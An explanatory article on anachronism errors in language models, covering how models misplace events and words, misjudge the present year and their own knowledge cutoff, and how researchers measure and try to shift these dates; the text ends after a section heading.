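# Anachronism errors in language models: how they misplace events, words and the present date

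## What an anachronism error is and why language models make them

An anachronism is something placed in a time when it could not have existed, such as a wristwatch on a Roman soldier. Scholars have long used anachronisms to expose forgeries. In 1440 Lorenzo Valla argued that the Donation of Constantine, a decree that the emperor Constantine supposedly issued in 315 or 317, was a later invention. Part of the evidence was that the decree mentions Constantinople, a name the city received only in 330.

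An anachronism error is a statement or inference that puts an event, word, object or ability at a time when it could not have happened or existed, or that gets the present date wrong. Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, make four kinds of anachronism error, which require different tests.

### Four kinds of error

Impossible combinations of people, objects and events are the easiest anachronisms to recognise. *Beyond Confidence* (2026), a study of how well models predict their own performance, includes a question in which a man named Ralph speaks into his iPhone during the 1945 bombardment of Iwo Jima. Anachronisms involving recent inventions can be harder to recognise. When Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on statements about American presidents in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, it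 accepted as possible that George W. Bush and Barack Obama had used generative AI in office.

Anachronisms are harder to spot when a model reads later words, meanings or rules into an earlier source, because every word on the page may be genuine. In a letter from 1750, for example, a "computer" is a person who does calculations, so a model that takes it for a machine is applying a twentieth-century meaning. Models also make this error when they write. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found no evidence that simply prompting a modern model to write as a person of the past gives convincing results.

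A model that gets the present date wrong usually answers as if it were still the year in which its training text ended. The error can be obvious, as when Google's Gemini 3 disputed that the year was 2025, or almost invisible. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked Meta's Llama 3.1 70B about factory workers with a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre. The model used older, less strict American limits without saying that they might be out of date. The European Union had adopted that level as its limit in February 2024, two months after the date Meta gives for the end of the model's training text. The exchange mentioned no date that could have alerted a user to the error.

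Finally, a model can be wrong about when its knowledge ends. When asked, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gives September 2021 as its knowledge cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues asked it 1,713 questions about news events, and its scores were steady for events up to September 2023, then dropped sharply. A user who trusted the model's answer would overlook its partial knowledge of two years of events.

### How developers make a model, and how long people use it

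Developers build a language model in two stages. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. In post-training, it learns to follow instructions and act as an assistant. Anthropic (2026) says that Claude Sonnet 5.5 was pre-trained on large, diverse datasets for language ability, then given "substantial post-training" to make it an effective assistant. Together, the two stages produce a fixed set of weights, the numbers that determine what the model outputs.

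Pre-training text comes from many periods, and much of it carries no reliable date. A page about the 1890s may date from the 1890s, from 1960 or from last year. The text therefore contains many incompatible statements about who the president is or which telephone is the newest, each true when it was written. Most of the text also predates the final years of the training data. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) measured which year models treat as the present, both from their verb tenses and by asking them. They also counted the years that follow the word "In" in the pre-training text of OLMo 2, an open model. The most common year was 2008 in the first stage of pre-training and 2010 in the second, although the model's training data runs to December 2023.

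This mixture partly explains why models misplace things in time. A model can learn the date of an invention from an encyclopedia, but it learns far more from ordinary modern prose, where phones, planes and present-day meanings appear without dates because the writers took them for granted. Next-word prediction requires the model to keep periods apart only when doing so helps it predict the next word.

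Developers seldom make major updates to a model after releasing it. One reason, according to Pęzik and colleagues, is that training on new text can damage what the model has already learned, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. But people keep using the model. Anthropic has deprecated most of its models around a year after release, but some last longer. It released Claude Haiku 3 in March 2024 with a stated cutoff of August 2023 and, according to its *Model deprecations*, retired it on 20 April 2026. By then, the newest text in the model's training data was more than two and a half years old.

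*Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) distinguishes a standby state, in which the model is idle until a message arrives, from an active state, in which it writes a reply. The time between messages leaves no trace in the model, whether it lasts a minute or a month, so the model can only infer from the contents of the next message that time has passed.

Telling a model how much time has passed does little to help it take that time into account. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) examined whether models call software tools when a person aware of the elapsed time would want them to. Adding a note such as "2 minutes passed" to messages that already had timestamps brought most models no closer to the human choices, and the few that improved gained at most 1% to 4%.

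Any information about the present therefore has to be given to the model as text. It usually comes in the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer or the software places before the user's message. The system prompt often includes today's date and can also include facts from after the training text. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) cites a report that the system prompt of Anthropic's Claude app mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration on 20 January 2025, when the model's knowledge ended in November 2024. A programmer who connects to a model directly, without adding instructions, may not be giving it a date.

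### Five dates on one timeline

Much confusion about what a model "should" know comes from running together dates that lie years apart. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures that Pęzik and colleagues collected give this order, with a conversation in December 2026 added at the end:

| Date | What it is | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Self-reported cutoff | The model's answer when asked |
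| September 2023 | Effective cutoff | Tests of what the model knows |
| July 2024 | Stated training cutoff | The developer, OpenAI |
| 5 August 2025 | Release date | The developer, OpenAI |
| 5 December 2026 | Date of the conversation | The user's clock |

If this model took its self-reported cutoff for the present, it would be more than five years out.

The order of the last three rows is fixed, because training text must exist before the developer can release a model trained on it, and nobody outside the company can talk to the model before its release. Paleka and colleagues therefore treat the release date as a strict upper bound on how recent the information in the weights can be, excluding facts added by a later system prompt. The bound is weaker when a company serves a model only over the internet and could change it without announcing it, though most providers give a changed model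 a new version name.

Paleka and colleagues call the stated cutoff "more of a guideline than a guarantee". It may cover only the pre-training text and not material the developer gathered later for post-training. Some companies, including Mistral, don't publish one. The effective cutoff can be earlier or later than the stated one. For Llama 3.1 8B, Pęzik and colleagues found the drop in March 2023, nine months before the stated cutoff of December 2023. For xAI's Grok-3, they found it in mid-December 2024, slightly after the stated cutoff of November. An early drop can occur even when the stated cutoff is accurate, because people keep writing about an event for years, so the last months before any cutoff are thinly covered.

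Anthropic publishes two cutoff dates for its models, which show how old a model's knowledge can get while the model is still in use. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a product page with a table comparing several models, defines the "reliable knowledge cutoff" as the date through which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable", and gives February 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5. That model's training data runs to July 2025, according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*. Google Cloud gives the model's release date as 15 October 2025, and Anthropic still listed it as active in late 2026, about 21 months after its reliable knowledge cutoff. Newer models start with more recent knowledge. Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September 2026, has June 2026 for both cutoffs. But Anthropic promises to keep it available for at least a year after release, and by then its knowledge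 will be 14 months old.

### Comparing two dates

Every test of anachronism relies on the rule that a thing cannot appear in a source or scene dated before the thing's earliest possible date. To apply the rule, a reasoner needs to know both dates and compare them.

Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman write this out for presidents and inventions. Let a president's term run from year *a* to year *b*, and let *t* be the first year in which an invention was available. The president could have used it in office if and only if the interval from *a* to *b* overlaps the interval from *t* onwards, which comes down to *b* ≥ *t*. John Quincy Adams left office in 1829 and practical photography dates from 1839, so no photograph can show Adams as a sitting president. (GPT-4.1 accepted that one too.)

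Two people could have met only if the younger was born before the older died. Rutherford Hayes died in January 1893 and Dwight Eisenhower was born in October 1890, so their lives overlapped by a little over two years. GPT-4.1 first answered that the two could not have met, then identified the overlap and called a meeting chronologically possible but implausible. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman dropped questions of this form because overlapping dates establish only that a meeting was possible, while the model's answers also took into account how likely it was.

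The comparison works in only one direction. A quill pen in a scene set in 2020 is odd but not impossible, and a document free of later words may still be a careful forgery. Earliest dates are also imprecise, since years can pass between an invention and its ordinary use. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman leave out any president whose term overlaps the period between a technology's invention and its first recorded use in the White House. *AnachroBench* (Park, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a test that inserts modern objects into old photographs, uses pictures from before 1930 and objects invented or widely adopted only after 1930. These precautions are sensible, but they limit the published scores to clear cases and leave out the periods where a historian's doubtful cases often fall.

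The same comparison applies to the other kinds of error. The earliest date for a word in a document is its first attestation, the earliest known use of the word or of the relevant sense. A model that correctly reports an event nobody could have predicted must have been given text from after that event. The present date can't be earlier than any past event a user mentions. If a user's message refers to something that happened in 2026, the year is at least 2026, even if the training text suggests an earlier one.

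### Not knowing a date and not using it

A model that gets the comparison wrong may lack one of the dates, or it may have both and fail to compare them. The wrong answer looks the same either way. GPT-4.1 may have accepted generative AI in the Bush White House because it had poor information about when the technology arrived, as Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman suspect. It could equally have been able to give both dates correctly when asked, but failed to use them here.

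Their ordering tests do separate not knowing a date from failing to use it. Before asking a model to put a list of presidents in order, they asked in a separate query for the year each one took office, and they kept only the names for which the model gave exactly the right year, so missing dates could not explain any remaining mistakes. GPT-4.1 still could not reliably use the dates it knew. It put ten presidents in the right order in only 36% of trials, and thirty in none. GPT-5, set to medium or high reasoning effort so that it works through a problem at length before answering, ordered every list perfectly, up to all 43 names.

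A cruder check is to give the model the date. Park and colleagues ask models that take images as well as text whether a doctored photograph fits its stated country and period. One model identified a drone in a picture and still judged the scene consistent with France between 1870 and 1919. On 84 hard pairs of original and doctored photographs, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, went from 10.7% correct to 92.9% when a note named the inserted object and gave the period when it was invented or spread. The note also draws attention to the object, and Park and colleagues caution that the result does not separate missing knowledge from a failure to pick out the evidence. When they asked GPT-4o to state its evidence on the same doctored pictures, none of its 60 wrong answers mentioned the inserted object. This could be because GPT-4o overlooked the object or because it did not know the object's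 date.

Giving Llama 3.2 11B a note with the date did not change its score, which was 4.8% both with and without the note.

Anyone checking a model can easily use the ordering procedure by asking for each date alone in a fresh conversation before asking for the judgement that depends on them. If a date is wrong, the model needs a source where it can look it up. If both dates are right but the judgement is still wrong, more facts are unlikely to help, and it makes more sense to have the model write down and compare the dates before it answers.

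Researchers who test models on past events have the opposite problem, a model with information from after the period being tested. Look-ahead bias is the error of testing a forecaster on past events when it already has information about the outcome, as when an analyst asks a model trained on text up to 2024 to predict the share prices of 2022. Temporal leakage occurs when later material gets into a body of text, or a model, that is meant to stop at an earlier date. It can happen even when every page is old. Paleka and colleagues searched the web for "jan 6", limiting the results to before 2020, and an article about how the Electoral College works ranked high on the list. They attribute its position to the events of 6 January 2021, which had probably influenced the search engine's ranking.

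## Finding out which year a model takes it to be

A model that gets no date in its system prompt still writes as if some year were the present. It continues a sentence about 1990 with "there were" and one about 2040 with "there will", and most assistants name a year when a user asks for one. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that in models trained to follow instructions, the year implied by verb tense and the year the model states are usually both within a year of the training cutoff. But the two years come from different stages of training, and changing one generally doesn't change the other.

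### The year implied by verb tense

The associative current year is the year at which a model switches from past tense to present or future tense. To find it, a tester gives the model "In 1950 there", "In 1951 there" and so on, and reads off the probability of each possible next word. "Was" and "were" count as past, while "is", "are" and "will" count as present or future. The associative current year is the first year *y* in the tested range for which

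*p<sub>y</sub>*(past) < *p<sub>y</sub>*(present or future).

Present and future share a group because English does not always distinguish them. A sentence that begins "In 2025 there is" may describe the present or mention an election scheduled for later.

The probabilities in this example are made up:

| Year in the prompt | "was" + "were" | "is" + "are" + "will" |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.81 | 0.13 |
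| 2021 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| 2022 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| 2023 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 0.20 | 0.73 |

In 2022 the past tense is still slightly ahead. In 2023 it falls behind for the first time, so this imaginary model has an associative current year of 2023. The rows add up to less than 1 because other words could also come next. In the real models that van Adrichem and colleagues tested, the five verb forms took over 90% of the probability on average, so ignoring the other words loses little information. The rule also ignores how quickly the tense changes. A model that shifts gradually from past to future over a decade can have the same associative current year as one that switches within a year.

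Because a single phrase is a narrow basis for a measurement, they also tried six other openings, including "In the magic show in [year], there magically". These produced the same switch when they counted a whole dictionary of verb forms instead of five. They also scored complete sentences in which the verb comes before the year, such as "The mood was celebratory in [year]" and the same sentence with "is". They report the same shift, although the clearest pattern is that sentences in both tenses become more probable as the year approaches the training cutoff and then drop sharply in probability. The wording must not move the point of view to another year, as "In 2030, they said that in 2027 there" does, because the right verb is then "were" whatever the present year is.

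### Results on thirteen models

Van Adrichem and colleagues ran the test on 13 base models, which have had only pre-training. They also tried a version that adds a month to the prompt.

| Base model | Training cutoff | Associative current year | With months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (three sizes), GPT-NeoX-20B, GPT-J-6B | September 2020 | 2019 or 2020 | May 2020 to January 2021 |
| Falcon-RW-7B | January/February 2023 | 2021 | May 2022 |
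| OLMo-7B | February/March 2023 | 2022 | January 2023 |
| RedPajama-7B | June 2023 | 2021 | January 2023 |
| OLMo 2 1B | December 2023 | 2023 | January 2024 |
| OLMo 2 7B | December 2023 | 2024 | January 2029 |
| Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | 2022 | April 2023 |

The associative year was off from the cutoff year by 0.85 years on average. Perplexity dating, an older method that finds which dated version of a text a model predicts best, was off by 2.71 years on the same models.

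The 13 models have only two cutoff years between them, so guessing 2023 for every model would give an average error of 1.15 years, not much worse than the test's 0.85. The better evidence is that the estimates for the two groups don't overlap. The test dated all five models with a 2020 cutoff to 2019 or 2020, and all eight with a 2023 cutoff to between 2021 and 2024. It clearly picks up something about when the training text ended, but a sample with more varied cutoffs would better show how precise it is.

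The errors also tend to be early. Of the 13 associative years, eight are too early, four are exact and one is too late. This could be because training data has little text about the last months before a cutoff, and because people write about a year in the future tense before it arrives. When the test is used to date an undocumented base model, the actual cutoff may therefore be a year or two after the result.

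Adding the month reduced the average error only slightly, to nine months, but one model accounts for more than half of that. The estimate for OLMo 2 7B was January 2029, five years late, while the other twelve were off by less than five months on average. The version without the month gave 2024 for OLMo 2 7B. It is therefore sensible to run both versions, since a gap that wide is a sign that at least one of them has failed.

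Van Adrichem and colleagues tried two ways of testing OLMo 2 with recent events, and neither worked. They gave the models 29 openings about events from 2010 to 2028, such as "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there". The models mostly used the past tense throughout, even for Olympic Games well after their training text ended.

They also asked the models for the latest example of 18 recurring things, including the last football World Cup host and the current British prime minister. The base models gave an answer that was correct at their cutoff 4% of the time and a real but outdated one 81% of the time. After instruction training, the models declined to answer 54% of the prompts and were up to date on 25%. Larger models may recall such facts better than these small ones, but a user who infers a model's "present" from the office-holders it names is likely to date it too early.

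### Tense counts in the training text

Researchers can trace the associative year to its source in OLMo 2 because the Allen Institute for AI publishes the model's training text as well as its weights. Pre-training ran in two stages, a long one on general web text and a shorter one on a smaller, better-quality selection. Van Adrichem and colleagues sampled the text from each stage and counted how often each year appeared with each tense. They then applied the same crossing rule to these counts that they had applied to the models.

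A count of only the exact phrase "In [year] there" followed by a verb put the switch at 2020 in the first stage's text and 2024 in the second's. A looser count, of sentences containing both "in [year]" and one of the five verbs, put it at 2017 and 2023. The models also shifted later, the 1B model (about a billion weights) from 2021 to 2023 and the 7B model from 2022 to 2024. The associative year stayed roughly constant within each stage, changed between stages, and persisted through post-training.

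The associative year depends on the tense used with each year. The number of mentions does not determine it, since the most common years, 2008 and 2010, come long before the switch. Text about 2008 is overwhelmingly in the past tense, while a larger share of the text about 2023 was written in that year or earlier and uses the present or future tense.

This is good evidence, but it is a correlation in one family of models, and the two stages differ in many ways besides their verb tenses. A decisive experiment would change the tenses in the pre-training text and train a new model on it. That would be expensive, and the study did not include it.

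### The year a model names

The declarative current year is the year a model gives when asked what year it is. Van Adrichem and colleagues use ten prompts in two forms. Base models get text to continue, such as "Today, the year is" or "Write a story. Story: The year is". Models that follow instructions get questions and requests, such as "As of today, what is the year?" or "Write a yearly summary, log the current year at the top." For each prompt they take the model's most probable answer, then average the ten answers and round to the nearest year.

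An average of ten answers can hide a lot of disagreement. After pre-training, OLMo 2 1B had a declarative year of 2011, but its answers had a standard deviation of 15 years and an average probability of only 6%, so 2011 hardly describes a belief about the date. After supervised fine-tuning, the first step of post-training, in which a model learns from example requests and replies, all ten prompts produced 2023 and the average probability rose to 60%. The researchers had to search for ten prompts that would get a year out of every version of the model, and other wordings may well produce refusals or odd answers.

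Fine-tuning could have this effect by teaching the model to answer the question properly, or by supplying the year, since 2023 was also the most common year in the fine-tuning text. To separate these two explanations, van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned the 1B base model again on altered text.

In the no-years experiment, the researchers removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, which left 76% of the examples. The model trained on the rest answered 2021 on nine of the ten prompts and gave no year on the other. Learning to follow instructions was therefore enough to make the answers agree with one another. The model gave its answer an average probability of 19%, compared with 47.5% for a control model trained on the unaltered text. The control's answer was also later, at 2023.

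The shifted-years experiment kept all the examples and added a constant to every four-digit number in them. It produced eight models, with shifts from 35 years back to 200 years forward. Seven had the intended declarative year, including one that gave the year as 2223 after its fine-tuning text was shifted from 2023 to 2223. The eighth was off by one year.

The declarative year depends heavily on which years the fine-tuning text mentions. A developer who fine-tunes a new model on old conversations risks training it to answer "what year is it?" with an outdated year, even if its pre-training text is recent.

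### Tracing the two years inside the model

Two numbers that agree might come from a single source inside the model. To test this, van Adrichem and colleagues altered OLMo 2 7B's activations, the values it computes at each layer while processing a prompt, and observed what happened to its output.

For the associative year they used distributed alignment search, a method from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). It works on pairs of prompts, for example "In 1960, there" and "In 2040, there". The activations at a given word and layer form a long list of numbers, *h*. The method searches for a direction *w* in the space of such lists, and then replaces the 1960 prompt's value along that direction with the 2040 prompt's value:

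*h*<sub>new</sub> = *h*<sub>1960</sub> + (*w*·*h*<sub>2040</sub> − *w*·*h*<sub>1960</sub>)*w*, where *w* has length 1.

Everything else about the 1960 prompt stays the same. If the model now continues with "will" instead of "was", the direction carries the information that determines the tense. The score is the share of new pairs for which the swap produces the tense that fits the second year.

A single direction was enough from layer 4 to layer 22, at the last piece of the year (OLMo 2 splits "2002" into "200" and "2"). A random direction scored 14%, which is the share of pairs where both years take the same tense, so nothing needs to change. The search found no usable direction in a copy of the model with random weights, so the result depends on what the model learned and not on the search alone.

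In another control, the researchers took the replacement value from a sum, such as "999 - 1 + 1789 is", in which 1789 is only a number. The swap still worked more than 90% of the time in several early layers, but it failed by the last layers. In the early layers, then, the direction may represent little more than a four-digit number and its rough size, with its role as a date emerging later. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* reports a similar problem, in which an apparent representation of the relation between two words turned out to break down into representations of the words themselves.

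Swaps of this kind also have a more basic problem, which is that they can push a model into internal states that it does not reach on ordinary text. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) showed that common interventions, including a version of this search, often do this. Such states can activate normally inactive pathways and still give the expected output. Van Adrichem and colleagues partly addressed the concern by repeating the tracing with a cruder method. They set the output of parts of the network to zero, five layers at a time, and saw which deletions disturbed the tense. Early layers at the year and late layers at the final word mattered most, which fits the first result. Setting outputs to zero is artificial too, but the two methods seem unlikely to agree by chance.

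The declarative year showed no such pattern. Van Adrichem and colleagues applied the same deletions to four ways of asking for the date, from "What is the current year?" to "Date today:", each with ten sets of worked examples placed in front. The results were fairly stable within any one wording, but the layers and words that mattered changed between wordings. The most influential position was often the first word of the prompt, even when that word had nothing to do with time. Models tend to direct spare attention to the first position, so deleting it disturbs many tasks.

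The comparison is a little uneven because the study reports searching for a single direction only for the associative year, so it could have missed one for the declarative year. The tracing also appears to have used the base version of OLMo 2 7B, before the fine-tuning that makes the declarative year stable, so it would be worth repeating on the fine-tuned model. For now, we can safely conclude only that the two years do not share an obvious mechanism.

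### Three attempts to change the year

A developer updating a model would want both years to advance together. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried three ways of doing this on versions of OLMo 2 1B.

The simplest was a system prompt reading "The current year is [target year]", which they tested with all 351 years from 1900 to 2250. A model fine-tuned in the ordinary way named the right year in 50.7% of cases. A model whose fine-tuning examples had included a one-line system prompt with the year 2023 named it in 94.6% and was off by less than half a year on average. The prompt hardly affected the associative year, which matched the target in only 1.7% of cases even in the better model.

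The 1.7% is correct but misleading about the practical problem, because most of the 351 targets are dates that no developer would set. The associative year stayed between 2019 and 2030 whatever year the prompt gave, so all the matches, about six of them, came from the twelve target years in that range. These are the realistic dates for a model with a 2023 cutoff, and the system prompt worked for about half of them.

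The other two methods changed the model's weights. One was the fine-tuning on shifted years described above, and the other was weight editing, which directly alters a small part of the network to replace what it has learned. Van Adrichem and colleagues used two editing methods, ROME and MEMIT. According to *COMPKE* (2025), a test of edited models, ROME finds the layer that holds a fact and makes one small change there, while MEMIT changes several layers at once so that it can alter many facts together. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), which introduced MEMIT, reports that MEMIT can handle a hundred times as many edits as other approaches.

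ROME suits the declarative year, which can be edited as a single fact. The associative year is spread over hundreds of links between years and tenses. Moving the present back to 1988 requires linking each year from 1988 to the early 2020s to the present or future tense, so van Adrichem and colleagues used MEMIT, which can make many edits at once. They trained the edit on phrases like "During [year] she" and tested it on "In [year] there", so it could not succeed by memorising the test phrase.

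The table gives the results for eight target years. In each cell, the declarative year comes first and the associative year second.

| Target | System prompt | Shifted fine-tuning | ROME edit | MEMIT edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 / 2022 | 1988 / 2020 | 1988 / 2023 | 2023 / 1988 |
| 2005 | 2005 / 2020 | 2005 / 2020 | 2005 / 2023 | 2023 / 1999 |
| 2008 | 2008 / 2020 | 2008 / 2020 | 2008 / 2022 | 2023 / 2005 |
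| 2017 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2022 | 2022 / 2017 |
| 2029 | 2029 / 2029 | 2030 / 2029 | 2029 / 2022 | 2023 / 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041 / 2024 | 2041 / 2040 | 2041 / 2020 | 2023 / 2041 |
| 2058 | 2058 / 2030 | 2058 / 2050 | 2058 / 2022 | 2023 / 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223 / 2023 | 2223 / 2022 | 2223 / 2020 | 2022 / 2223 |

Shifted fine-tuning moved the associative year further than prompting did. It came close to the targets of 2029 and 2041, and less close to 2058. Models tuned toward earlier years all stayed at 2020, and the one tuned toward 2223 fell back to 2022. MEMIT brought the associative year within six years of every target but left the declarative year at 2022 or 2023. ROME changed the declarative year but not the associative year.

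MEMIT also produced the cleanest switch. For each year, Van Adrichem and colleagues took the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct tense, then averaged over the years, so a perfect model would score 0. MEMIT scored 0.10 or less for every target, and no other method scored below 0.30.

The eight trials apply one edit at a time. A next step would be to combine edits, using MEMIT for the tense and a system prompt for the stated year. The combination might well work, since each method leaves the other year nearly unchanged, but it needs testing, including for damage to the model's other abilities.

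Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest that prompting does little to change the link between year and tense because ordinary language repeats that link so often. They point to Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), who found in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that the internal arrangement of the months survived even after they removed from the training text every sentence that mentioned two months together. The parallel is suggestive, but that experiment changed the training text, so it does not directly explain why an instruction in a prompt has so little effect.

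Results from other model families are also less uniform than the OLMo 2 figures suggest. Van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the system prompt test on nine models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 families:

| Model | Declarative year matches target | Associative year matches target |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
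| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 57.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

They conclude that prompting does not reliably shift the associative year, though it sometimes does. In Qwen 3.5 27B, the prompt moved it to exactly the right year for about 187 of the 351 targets, many of which must be decades or centuries from anything in the training text. In Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3.5 2B, the associative year matched the target slightly or considerably more often than the declarative year did. So an associative year that is hard to shift is common but not universal. Model size does not explain the differences, since scores both rise and fall as models get larger within each family. Anyone who relies on a date in the system prompt should measure both years on the model they use.

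### Choosing a tense and reasoning about a date

The associative year is based on one narrow behaviour, which is how a base model continues phrases such as "In 2022 there". The model is predicting the text of a document that could have been written in 2019 or in 2023, so the result reflects the mix of such documents in its training data. Van Adrichem and colleagues did not test whether a model with a shifted associative year also calculates someone's age differently or names a different telephone as the newest.

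Models can use a stated date in tasks that don't depend on verb tense. In *Temporal Understanding under Deictic Frame of Reference*, Zhang and Rayz (2025) gave four models a timeline and a current date, such as "Current time: 1905", then asked them to rate how close an event was to the current time on a scale from 0 to 1. They removed the names from the timelines so that the models could not rely on remembered history, and they moved the "current time" along each one. All four models' ratings peaked at the stated present and fell for about 50 years on either side. Beyond that, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 mini became erratic and sometimes rated very distant events as close. A model can do this task by comparing two numbers in the prompt, so success does not require a settled sense of the present. However, the results show that a model that scores poorly on the tense test may still be using the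 date it was given.

A model can also name the right year and still use it incorrectly. In January 2026, Landymore (2026), in *Google's AI Insists That Next Year Is Not 2027*, asked several assistants whether 2027 was next year. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 first answered no, then correctly gave the date as 15 January 2026, and only then corrected its answer.

The gap between the two measurements fits a pattern from research on grammar. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared two ways of testing whether a model has learned a rule. After "The keys to the cabinet", for example, a tester can read the probabilities of "are" and "is" directly or ask the model which word is likely to come next. The two methods gave different results, and the gap grew as the question became less like plain next-word prediction. Song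 and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models and also concluded that answers to questions should not stand in for the probabilities. A tester therefore cannot find the associative year by asking a model which tense it would use.

Many companies don't provide access to these probabilities. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a contributor quotes the error message that users can expect from the GPT-5 series: the probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models". Testers of such models can still measure the declarative year by asking for it in several wordings, with no date in the system prompt, and recording how far the answers spread. For the associative year, they could have the model complete the same sentence many times and count how often it uses each tense. This is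 slower and less exact than reading the probabilities, and a chat model may comment on the sentence instead of finishing it.

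## Finding where a model's knowledge ends, and whether the model knows it

The tense test gives one date for a base model's whole training text. But a model's knowledge of tax law can be two years older than its knowledge of football, and anyone using it for tax advice needs the date for tax law. Researchers can measure an effective cutoff more directly by comparing how well a model predicts older and newer versions of the same document, or by asking it about events whose dates are known.

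### Perplexity on dated documents

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, defined the effective cutoff separately for each source of text. A model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia, for example, is the date of the Wikipedia version that the model predicts best. They measured this with perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable. For a text of *N* tokens (words or pieces of words),

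perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(token *i* | all earlier tokens) ).

A model that gave every token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take about 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia articles and collect each one as it stood in every month from April 2016 to April 2023.
2. Compute the model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version.
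3. For each month, discard the highest and lowest 2.5% of the values and average the rest, so that a page that was briefly blank or redirected does not distort the result.
4. Rescale the monthly averages to run from 0 to 1. The month with the lowest value is the effective cutoff.

The method gave the same results with as few as 100 articles but became unreliable at 50. Newspaper articles seldom change after publication, so Cheng and colleagues used a different set of *New York Times* articles for each month and looked for the point where perplexity began to rise.

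Models trained on the Pile, a public collection of text, had their lowest perplexity on Wikipedia versions from March 2020, the date of the Pile's copy of Wikipedia. RedPajama-7B's training text included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model best predicted versions from the middle of 2019.

The RedPajama text is public, so Cheng and colleagues could look for the reason. For each Wikipedia article, they retrieved the ten closest matches in the training text, kept the near-copies and dated each one by the monthly version of the article it most resembled. Over 80% of the copies matched versions from before 2023. Most came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. Ai2 (2025), the institute that makes OLMo, explains that even a recent crawl can include outdated pages.

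Developers try to remove repeated text, but their software misses copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbers. One collection, RefinedWeb, excludes wikipedia.org but still contains Wikipedia text that other sites had copied. Removing duplicates can also make the effective cutoff earlier. The Pile deliberately includes its 2020 Wikipedia copy three times, and a model trained on a version without the repeats best predicted text from an earlier date.

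Given these results, the 2.71-year average error that van Adrichem and colleagues reported for perplexity dating is an error only if the aim is to find out when the training text ends. For GPT-J-6B, perplexity gave a date six months before the end of the training text, but it was the right date for the model's copy of Wikipedia. For OLMo 2, it gave late 2018, over five years before the training cutoff. That date may well be accurate for the model's Wikipedia text, but it is little help in finding out whether the model has information about 2022.

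### Questions about dated events

Perplexity requires access to a model's probabilities. LLMLagBench, the test by Pęzik and colleagues, needs only the model's answers:

1. Sample about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, group them by topic within each day, and have a language model draft questions from the most widely reported stories.
2. Check the roughly 8,400 drafts by hand and keep those whose answers nobody could have worked out before the event. The researchers kept 1,713, about seven a week. They rejected a question about the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021, for example, because the holiday is always on 5 May.
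3. Put every question to the model being tested, with an instruction not to speculate and to write "I don't know" if it does not know.
4. Have another language model score each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the reference answer. On 500 questions, its scores agreed closely with those of two people (Cohen's kappa of 0.81 and 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).
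5. Put the scores in date order and search for the points where the average drops.

The search uses an algorithm called PELT, which cuts the series into segments so as to minimise

Σ *C*(segment) + *βk*.

Here *C* measures how much the scores within a segment vary, *k* is the number of cuts and *β* is a penalty for each cut. For example, if the scores are 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0 and *C* is the sum of squared distances from the segment's average, then without a cut the average is 1 and the total is 6. One cut in the middle reduces *C* to 0 but adds *β*, so the algorithm makes the cut if *β* is less than 6. Without a penalty, it could cut wherever neighbouring scores differ. The tester does not have to choose the number of drops in advance.

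Lucky guesses have little effect on the result. One model that Pęzik and colleagues examined got full marks on 20 of 252 questions about events after its cutoff, but the algorithm still found the boundary.

It is important to record refusals separately, because a model that declines to answer scores no better than one that doesn't know the answer. A tester who looked only at scores could conclude that the model's knowledge ends earlier than it does. *TiEBe* (2025), a test of notable events around the world, found unusually high refusal rates in the model Sabiá-3, even for events before its stated cutoff.

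### Why one model can show several drops

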